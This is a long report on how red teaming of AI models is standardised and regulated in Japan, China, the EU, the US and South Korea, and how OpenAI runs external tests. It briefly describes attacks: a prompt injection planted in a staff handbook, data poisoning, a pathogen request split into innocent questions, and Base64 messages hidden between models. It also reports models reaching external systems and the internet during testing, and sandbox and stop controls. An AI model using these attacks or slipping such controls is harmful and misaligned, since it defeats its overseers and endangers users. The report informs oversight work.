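The consortium therefore includes firms with opposite interests. A model developer would probably like a standard that is cheap to meet. A testing firm earns more if the standard requires a lot of testing, and more still if customers believe the firm understands the text better than its competitors do. Reid is a recognised authority on software testing, so there were good reasons to choose him. But ETRI expects Part 2 to become a basis for official testing and certification, and the firm whose director co-edited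 it could sell those services.

KISA, South Korea's internet security agency, publishes security guidance for companies but is not among the partners named in the consortium. A Korean developer may therefore have a national guide from one public body and an international standard edited by another.

### Singapore's proposal

Singapore proposed the companion specification, 42119-8, on judging the quality of systems that take text prompts and produce text. Its government presented the project publicly in April 2026, when it hosted a meeting of ISO's AI committee with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the specification the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. The project had started months earlier, on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*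 entry for Part 8. It has the same status code as the red-teaming specification, though ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* adds that a working group has prepared a draft.

The British standards body, BSI, published the full proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, with a form for comments. The proposers' reasons are that methods for testing these systems are fragmented and that industry, "including model developers", increasingly wants standard ones. As examples of current practice, they cite the Japanese red-teaming guide and joint tests by several countries' AI safety institutes. They also mention two free testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's own Moonshot.

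National guidance can become an international standard when a safety institute writes a guide for companies in its own country and a proposer elsewhere cites it as existing practice, which gives a working group a reason to follow it. The group may also repeat the guide's gaps. Like the Japanese guide, the proposal rules out setting a minimum number of prompts.

The proposal covers a narrower kind of red teaming than 42119-7. It includes attacks made through prompts but leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data that a system learns from or uses. Some attacks could count as either. The instruction planted in the staff handbook is an indirect prompt injection, but the Japanese ministry's guideline now counts tampering with documents that a chatbot retrieves as data poisoning. Unless the working group settles this, two testers following the same standard could disagree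 on whether to try the handbook attack.

### China's working group and its company drafters

TC260, the Chinese standards body behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, set up a separate working group on AI safety, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then, AI safety had belonged to a working group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, lists WG9's leaders. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that builds models and studies their safety. The four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, a think tank under the industry ministry, a research institute of the police ministry and a national centre for evaluating security products.

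None of the five leaders is a company employee, but some have conflicts of interest. Zhou's laboratory develops the kind of model that the standards will cover. The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, runs its own AI safety benchmark and publishes anonymised results. A WG9 standard that resembled this benchmark would make CAICT's tests more important.

Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft China's Ethics-Safety Guidelines 1.0 of May 2026, together with Tsinghua University and a standards institute. Naming the drafters is more open than issuing a text under a ministry's name alone, but the list doesn't show who proposed or opposed a requirement, or whether a company wanted stricter or looser rules on testing.

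At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating the risks of frontier models and for countries to recognise each other's test results. TC260's list of priorities for the year, published four days later, includes the safety of agents, guardrails and chatbots that imitate people, but has no separate entry for frontier risks or red teaming. Zhou may have been describing a longer-term aim, since the group still had to write its full programme.

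TC260 can work fast when a risk is urgent. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database about security risks in OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly in China. By April TC260 had published a draft guide on how to install, configure, use and remove it safely. The Japanese ministry left agents out of its guideline, saying the technology was changing too fast to define the threats. TC260 avoided this problem by writing about one product, though such a guide will also go out of date sooner.

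### Britain and the United States

Researchers in Britain were advising the government on red teaming before the government had an institute to write guidance. On 12 September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, held an online workshop to inform ministers' thinking before the AI Safety Summit that November. The participants came from universities, charities, companies, law firms and government.

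*Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion. The group wanted a shared vocabulary first, because people used the term "red teaming" so loosely. It considered red teaming useful for known risks but poor at finding unknown ones or those that build up slowly. The group thought that if the government made anything compulsory, it should be risk management as a whole rather than a single method such as red teaming.

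That last piece of advice would have suited companies that didn't want a testing requirement. A careful researcher might also say the same about a method with known limits. The summary gives the group's joint conclusions, so readers can't use it to decide between these explanations.

In the United States, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write the drafts, and the public comments on them several times. Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in a law that took effect in 2021. NIST began with a list of questions in July 2021, then published a concept paper, and then two full drafts in 2022. It received about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations before it issued the framework in January 2023.

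Commenting early matters more under this system than in Japan, because a company can answer NIST's questions before NIST has drafted any text. NIST has posted comments on its website, so anyone can see what a company wanted. Checking whether the company succeeded takes longer, because it means comparing hundreds of submissions with each draft.

### Whether companies weaken the rules they help to write

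Critics of company participation argue that a developer has an incentive to keep guidance vague. It can accept a requirement to "test the system before release" and resist one that specifies 5,000 test attempts. It can also steer the guidance towards what it already does, so that a smaller competitor has to do extra work and the developer doesn't. People who might object, such as users whose data could leak, seldom have a representative who can attend two years of meetings.

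The usual argument for involving companies is that only they know how their systems work. An official who has never run a language model for a million users may ask for an impossible test or miss an attack that engineers see every week. Companies are also more likely to follow advice they helped write, which matters when the advice is voluntary.

Both arguments can explain the same text. The Singaporean proposal sets no minimum number of prompts, which would save developers money. But a fixed minimum could also mislead, because a team could reach it by rewording a single attack. Settling the dispute would take some record of who asked for what, as well as the document itself.

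### What companies asked for in Japan

The Japanese ministry kept such a record. Its consultation ran for five weeks over the New Year and received 52 submissions, 14 from organisations and 38 from individuals. The ministry split these into numbered comments and answered each one. Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Salesforce, Fujitsu, Toshiba and Rakuten took part. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are not listed as respondents, although many Japanese companies build on their models. If only the developers know the systems, some of the best-informed organisations did not comment under their own names.

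The first 40 comments deal with the guideline's background, scope and list of threats. Organisations made 27 of them and individuals 13. Five led to changes:

- PwC, a consultancy, wanted human error, such as a wrong setting, to count as a main threat. The ministry mentioned it in a footnote.
- PwC also asked for help in judging how likely an attack is. The ministry added two factors, whether the system connects to the outside and who uses it.
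- Fujitsu and Salesforce each pointed out that attackers can tamper with the documents a chatbot retrieves. The ministry added a footnote about this.
- An individual objected to a passage about system prompts and stored documents that "should not be disclosed". The commenter feared that companies would quote it to avoid showing copyright holders what they had stored. The ministry changed "disclosed" to "output".

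None of these changes weakens the guideline. The three that companies asked for add a warning or make the advice easier to apply. The point about retrieved documents is the kind of technical knowledge that supporters of company participation expect companies to contribute. Companies had little reason to raise the problem that the individual commenter raised, which shows the limits of relying on them.

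Cisco and Palo Alto Networks asked the ministry to include AI agents in the guideline, and Cisco said it was contradictory to describe agents as a new threat and then leave them out. The ministry refused. Both companies sell security products, so a longer list of official threats could help their business. Cisco also twice recommended its own security framework as a reference, and Fujitsu linked to an article about a defence from its own laboratory. The ministry adopted neither suggestion. On this evidence, self-promotion was a more common problem than attempts to weaken the text.

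Cisco came closest to trying to limit the rules when it warned, in another comment, that a purely Japanese standard would raise costs for international companies. The ministry replied that it was only offering examples of possible measures, not requiring a national standard.

NACS, an association of consumer advisers, asked the ministry to insist on a minimum set of safeguards and eventually make them compulsory. It argued that consumers can't protect themselves from leaks or impersonation because they can't see inside an AI system. It also asked for help desks and for conversation records that users could save. The guideline fell far short of these requests. The ministry told other commenters that it contained examples and no penalties.

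The number of comments in such a record is a poor measure of opinion. Rakuten and a business federation, the Japan Association of New Economy, sent two almost identical comments. Two comments from individuals promoted the same filtering method in nearly the same words. Other commenters, concerned for artists who alter their pictures to make them unsuitable for AI training, asked the ministry to state that this is self-defence and not a data-poisoning attack. The ministry answered that the guideline is not a judgement on particular acts, and did not change the text.

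### What changed between the drafts

Both versions of the guideline's annex, which explains the defences in detail, are public. The final text of March 2026 has five changes of substance or wording from the draft of December 2025.

| Subject | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to resist harmful instructions | Names learning from human feedback as the example | Adds supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers |
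| Storing passwords and access keys | Lists environment variables first, then a key management system | Reverses the order and warns that an intruder could steal environment variables |
| A second model that checks prompts and answers | Calls it "LLM as a Judge" | Drops the term and keeps the advice |
| Asking the user before the system acts | Suggests asking each time | Suggests asking each time, after considering how the action would affect the user |
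| Where to read about new threats | Does not list OWASP | Adds OWASP |

The final version gives stricter advice about passwords than the draft, which treated environment variables as one of the options. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts. They are convenient, but anyone who breaks into the system may be able to read them. A company that follows the final version has a reason to pay for something safer.

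Only the change about asking the user for permission could loosen the guidance. A provider might now decide that an action is too minor to need permission, and it has a reason to do so because confirmation boxes annoy customers. There is also a good safety argument for the new wording, because people who have to approve every trivial step soon stop reading what they approve. The annex doesn't record who suggested the change.

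The comments and the two versions of the annex contain little sign that companies weakened this guideline after the draft appeared, but they are less informative about the months before. By December 2025 the guideline was already voluntary and left out agents, and those two decisions matter more than all the later edits. The cabinet's order had asked only for a guideline, which partly explains why it was voluntary. The decision to leave out agents took shape while a committee was meeting that had seven company employees among its ten members. Other companies then argued against that decision, so the industry did not have a single view.

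The committee's minutes name the speakers. In the December meeting, for example, the member from SB Intuitions asked about fixed benchmark datasets and AI security. Researchers who read all the minutes could find out whether a company employee argued for leaving agents out, or whether the officials had decided to exclude them before the first meeting.

Nobody outside ISO will be able to check 42119-7 as thoroughly. The public can see its scope, editor and stage of development. A standards shop may offer the final draft during the vote, as one did with Part 2, but the committee shares its earlier drafts and the comments on them only with the national bodies.

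## Where red teaming is required by law

Most of the guidance described so far is voluntary, but the European Union requires developers of the most capable models to red-team them and record the results. California requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

Official texts on testing differ in legal force:

| Degree of force | What it means for a company | Example |
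|---|---|---|
| Advice | It may ignore the text | Japan's red-teaming guide |
| Public commitment | It has given its word, and breaking it costs reputation | The American accord of September 2026 |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | It writes its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them | California's SB 53 |
| Duty to test | It has to test whether or not it ever promised to | The EU's AI Act |

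*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### The European duty to test

The AI Act's duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". This means a risk, specific to the most capable models, that could spread widely and do serious harm across the EU market, for instance to public health or security. The act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

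Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks. Recital 114, which explains the duty, adds that evaluation should happen in particular before the model first goes on the market. It allows internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so the act does not require external testers.

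The company with the document chatbot rents its model, so the duty under Article 55 falls on the model's developer. The developer has to look for systemic risks, and a leaked salary file is almost certainly not one, so Article 55 doesn't require either of them to try the handbook attack.

The article also requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The international specification on red teaming is not due until December 2027, so providers have had to meet this requirement without an agreed standard for the main method.

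### What the Code of Practice adds

For now, the EU offers providers a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet the duties in Article 55. Providers may comply in other ways, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed it.

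The code lists red teaming as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and simulations, so a signatory could in principle use other kinds of adversarial testing. But testers have to match the skill of the attackers the provider is worried about, and check whether safeguards hold up against jailbreaks. They also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while the Japanese guide sets no minimum.

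**External evaluators.** Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is no riskier than an earlier one that either passed the full process or was on the market before the code appeared. The second covers a provider that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. That provider may go ahead but must count the missing evaluation as an extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

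The second exception is reasonable while there are few outside evaluators, but providers could come to rely on it routinely, since a provider that offers poor terms will attract few applicants. The code limits this by requiring providers to give outside evaluators adequate time, access and computing power. A provider that had no outside evaluators must explain why in its report to the regulator.

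After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. These rules let outside testers publish serious flaws even if the company objects.

**Internal responsibility.** The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs that resemble the three lines model with a board committee on top:

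- a committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees the process
- executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them
- internal audit, with outside help where appropriate, checks whether the process is adequate

The executive responsible for monitoring must not also run research or product development. This addresses the risk that a product manager will rate a finding "medium" to save a launch date, because someone of equal rank has no launch to protect. Management must also oversee the supply of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone in these roles.

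Signatories evidently found this part hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on the four jobs because they most need clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it. The Code of Practice leaves the criteria to the provider, which must define and justify them in advance. This is the weakest point in the scheme, since a company with lenient criteria will find most risks acceptable.

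By the time the model goes on the market, the provider normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how it decided to proceed. The report includes all the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Enforcement after the 2026 amendment

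In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, those duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, as planned.

The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A single regulator can therefore examine both a developer's model and the chatbot it sells based on that model.

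The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, but prefers to begin with technical discussions.

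The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent providers requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. The questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

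### The United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test whether safeguards work.

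The law does not require anyone to red team a model. A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

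A company must keep the promises it makes in its framework. If the framework promises two weeks of external red teaming before each release and the company skips it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A framework that promises only "appropriate testing" is much harder to violate. This gives companies some incentive to be vague, although customers and journalists can compare the wording of published frameworks. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

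When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that no outside evaluators did. False statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

California law prohibits retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that would include many red teamers. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates on what the company has done about a report. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except for those that accuse them personally. An employee whose manager has suppressed a finding can therefore report it without going through that manager.

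An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law does not. The audits would have started only in 2030, because the California State Assembly committee wanted to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

In July 2026, Illinois adopted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits can show whether a company ran the tests it promised.

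New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the Californian law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for reporting, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

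The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. In August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, it finalised tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. The tests do not measure the safeguards against misuse of that ability. They stem from an executive order of 2 June, and no company has to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A White House official gave no immediate details of the measurements or of how results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not judge how much a pass meant (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

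### South Korea, China and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than a threshold amount of computing, which a decree sets at 10²⁶ operations. The decree also adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The act does not name red teaming, but a company would struggle to assess the risk of misuse without it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

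China requires tests before launch, mainly of chatbot output. Under Article 17 of its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) set numerical requirements for the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

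Under the 2024 text, a company that checks answers by hand must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit serves the same purpose as Scale AI's check for wrongful refusals. Testing with a fixed bank of questions is closer to benchmarking than to red teaming.

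These tests largely leave out the dangers of frontier models. ChinAI (2026), a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law. According to the summary, China does not oblige frontier developers to red team their models regularly, and relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and report promptly to the authorities. So a company must test whether its chatbot produces banned content before the public can use it, but need not keep red teaming its most capable model to see whether it could help with a cyberattack.

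The state-backed institute CAICT also tests models, though companies register voluntarily and receive certificates. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, mainly for the safety of the code they write, and rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to induce it. ChinAI points out that most of the published results are anonymous, so customers can't use them to avoid the worst model.

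Japan relies on a voluntary national guide to red teaming, although *Adopted AISI Guide to red teaming methodology on AI safety*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital policies, lists the guide under "testing requirement". Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 obliges companies that use AI to cooperate with government measures, but it does not require testing and contains no penalties. The government can investigate a harmful case and advise the company. This gives companies some reason to follow the guide, since a company under investigation would want to show that it had followed official advice.

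### One model released in five places

Suppose a company with yearly turnover of €20 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it to the public as a chatbot in March 2027. The company has signed the EU code, and the model meets all the South Korean conditions.

| Place | Must test | Must document | Must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic risks, by adversarial testing; outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Safety framework, evaluation results, reasons for release | Full report to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
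| United States | Whatever its own framework promises | Safety framework and risk assessments | Framework and summaries of assessments to the public; serious incidents to the states |
| South Korea | Risks throughout the system's life; no set method | Results of the risk work | Results to the science minister |
| China | Answers to banned and harmless questions | Security assessment | Assessment and algorithm registration to the authorities |
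| Japan | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific to testing |

In January the red team finds that the model will help plan an attack with a pathogen if the tester splits the request into ten innocent-looking questions. In the EU, the company can't release the model until it has reduced the risk to a level that meets the company's own criteria. If it releases the model anyway, it risks a fine of up to €600 million.

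In California, the outcome depends on what the company promised in its framework. If it promised not to release a model with this weakness, releasing one could cost it up to $1 million. If it promised only to consider the results, it could lawfully release the model but would have to publish a summary of the assessment. South Korea would expect the company to reduce the risk. The Chinese tests might never reveal the problem, because each of the ten questions looks harmless and the question banks deal mostly with banned content. Japan's guide would advise the company to fix it.

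A company that sells one model everywhere will probably fix it everywhere, since maintaining a weaker version for Japan saves little. It can also reuse much of the evidence, and Californian law accepts a larger published document that contains the required summaries. But this depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. A developer that doesn't could sell the same model in the United States under a framework that commits it to very little.

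### Whether the law should require red teaming now

One argument for requiring red teaming by law is that a developer that spends 20 business days on testing gives its rivals a month's lead unless they have to do the same. Another is that voluntary schemes work best on companies that would have tested anyway. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

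Some supporters of the European rules think the rules still rely too much on trust. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the ability to verify evaluation results, and to follow up its requests for information with its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed.

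Opponents reply that lawmakers would be writing into law methods that experts have not settled. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that an earlier draft of the EU code went far beyond "still-evolving norms" by giving external evaluators ample time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access. Industry bodies called the external assessments in a later draft "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. Companies that would pay for the tests have an obvious interest in saying so, but there is a shortage of qualified evaluators, and California's lawmakers planned for a similar shortage of auditors.

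A second submission, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, proposed encouraging external assessment only where a model adds new risks, the provider lacks its own expertise and suitable assessors are available. The final code has exceptions that resemble the first and third conditions, though this does not prove that the submission influenced the text. The code rightly makes no exception for providers with strong internal teams, because a skilled team can still be under pressure to approve a launch.

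A better objection is that companies can train their models specifically to pass a test set by law. If the law specifies 2,000 questions, the models will answer those well, but attackers will ask different ones. Participants at the 2023 British workshop preferred to make risk management compulsory instead, which would leave testers freer to change their methods.

The EU requires adversarial testing for a stated purpose but doesn't fix the prompts or a pass mark, so someone at the regulator has to judge whether a particular test was good enough. The AI Office can ask for access to a model and attack it, which gives the provider a reason to find the flaws first. If the law required only a red-team report, a provider could comply by submitting a tidy document from a weak team. The strength of the incentive depends on whether the office has enough skilled testers and uses its power. Mätzler notes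 that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but one adviser cannot check every provider's work.

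## Red teaming at American and European companies

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ red teams and also let outsiders attack their models. The table compares these four companies and the French developer Mistral on seven questions. Most figures are from single exercises in 2024 or 2025, because the companies rarely publish totals.

| Question | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Mistral |
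|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Staff, hired experts, research groups, governments | Its own red team; outside researchers | Staff, paid outsiders, governments | Staff outside the model team; outside groups; the British government | Little published |
| At what stage? | From early versions to released products | Models and finished products | While building safeguards and before release | During development and before release | Little published |
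| With what access? | Versions with and without safeguards | Depends on the product | From the public chatbot to versions without safeguards | Black-box, with adjustable filters | Little published |
| For how long? | Over 9,000 hours for GPT-5 | No general figure | Over 3,000 hours on one safeguard | "A number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 | Not published |
| On which risks? | Weapons, hacking, violence, prompt injection | Security flaws and harm to ordinary users | Mainly weapons, hacking and models' own misconduct | Harmful content, hacking, weapons, prompt injection | Little published |
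| Who receives the results? | An advisory group, then company leaders | Little published | The chief executive and a safety officer | The model team and a safety council | Not published |
| What is public? | System cards and method papers | Lessons and case studies | System cards and risk reports | Model cards and safety reports | Few test results |

A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes about a model, usually covering its safety tests. The company's own account is the only evidence for most of these answers.

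### How OpenAI organises an external test

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI plans a round of external red teaming. Employees first decide which dangers matter for the new model, because they have seen the early test results. They ask what could go wrong, who could be harmed and who might cause the harm. Outsiders can then widen the scope.

OpenAI chooses testers based on those dangers. For GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, hacking and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. The company also considers testers' age, gender, location and languages. OpenAI (2025) describes a standing Red Teaming Network of individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations.

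OpenAI then decides which version the testers will see. Two versions between the raw model and the released product are useful for testing. One has learned to refuse some requests but has few filters around it. The other has nearly all its safeguards but may lack the monitoring that catches abusive accounts. If a tester gets bomb-making instructions from the first, the training has failed, and if the same request also works on the second, so have the filters.

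The interface also affects what testers find. A programming interface lets them send prompts by script, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also built a platform that displays several answers side by side. Some testers get open-ended instructions, while others get a list of subjects, a description of the attacker and a set format for their findings. Each finding usually includes the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it.

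Afterwards, OpenAI's staff work out whether each answer broke a company policy. Sometimes no policy covers it, and they have to write one or change how the model should behave. Testers and staff may disagree about what is acceptable, but OpenAI decides.

The next step is to turn findings into tests that a computer can repeat. With DALL-E 3, testers found gaps involving misinformation, sexual images and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. DALL-E 3 relied on a language model to pass on users' requests, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused the bad ones or rewrote them safely. This is much cheaper than hiring the testers again. But GPT-4 both wrote prompts and judged the responses, so if it did not recognise a kind of harm, it could have left it out of the prompts and also missed it in the responses.

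Some findings lead to further research rather than a simple pass-or-fail test. Testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns words into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI then studied whether one model could hide a message that another could read.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external red teaming is expensive and that testers may suffer from spending their days thinking like criminals. Outside experts also see new models before their competitors do, which could help their own research or businesses. The paper ends with a call for "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for what testers discover. Otherwise, OpenAI would choose the testers, judge their findings and set the standard for release.

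The paper explains the method but gives no figures for testers or hours. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports more than 400 external testers and over 9,000 hours, an average of about 22 hours each. In one exercise, two outside groups spent two weeks trying prompt injections against ChatGPT's connections to other services and reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed its safeguards before release but left some known problems for later work. The card does not give their number or severity.

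### Who can hold back an OpenAI model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, contains its rules for releasing models. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has reduced the risks enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

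At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's announcement of the revision, the group can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, so the group can't stop a launch by itself. A board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's requirements depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

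In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to OpenAI (2026), it explains how the company's practices fit Californian law and the EU's code, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for the company's safety work. The new framework's risk process applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models used only by staff, when the danger is that a model might get round human oversight.

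That limit soon looked like a weakness, because the summer's most serious incidents happened before release. On 18 August OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal hacking test. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began rewriting its safety rules. A research model later gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

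During that second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter approach to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already write them.

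A safety case requires the people who want to proceed to show why the risk is acceptable. Usually, the red team has to show that something is wrong, and it may fail if it has too little time. A thin red-team report would be a gap in the safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation.

OpenAI described its new controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Next, staff may use it while the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public, with protections against misuse. The model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

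The review before staff use is the most important addition, because employees may give a new model access to code, internal documents and powerful computers months before any customer sees it. A company that tests only before public release has already been exposed to part of the risk by the time it tests.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's *Safety* page had listed Control Room, a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

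The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If a monitor misses the problem for two hours, or the employee on duty is afraid to interrupt an expensive run, the model keeps working. An agent can also send an e-mail or copy a password within 35 seconds. The figure is still useful because it is specific enough for an outsider to test, but so far OpenAI's account is the only evidence for it.

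Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring on site. They are METR, which measures what AI agents can do, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive models, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for examining models. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes, discussions with employees and publication. By talking to employees, assessors could learn whether a review ever changed a launch date, which they could not find out by prompting a model. The value of the assessments will depend on what the assessors are allowed to publish when OpenAI disagrees.

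### David Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's reply

The strongest public criticism of these arrangements came from David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped to draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. Ahmad and colleagues thanked him for his advice on their red-teaming paper. After resigning, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

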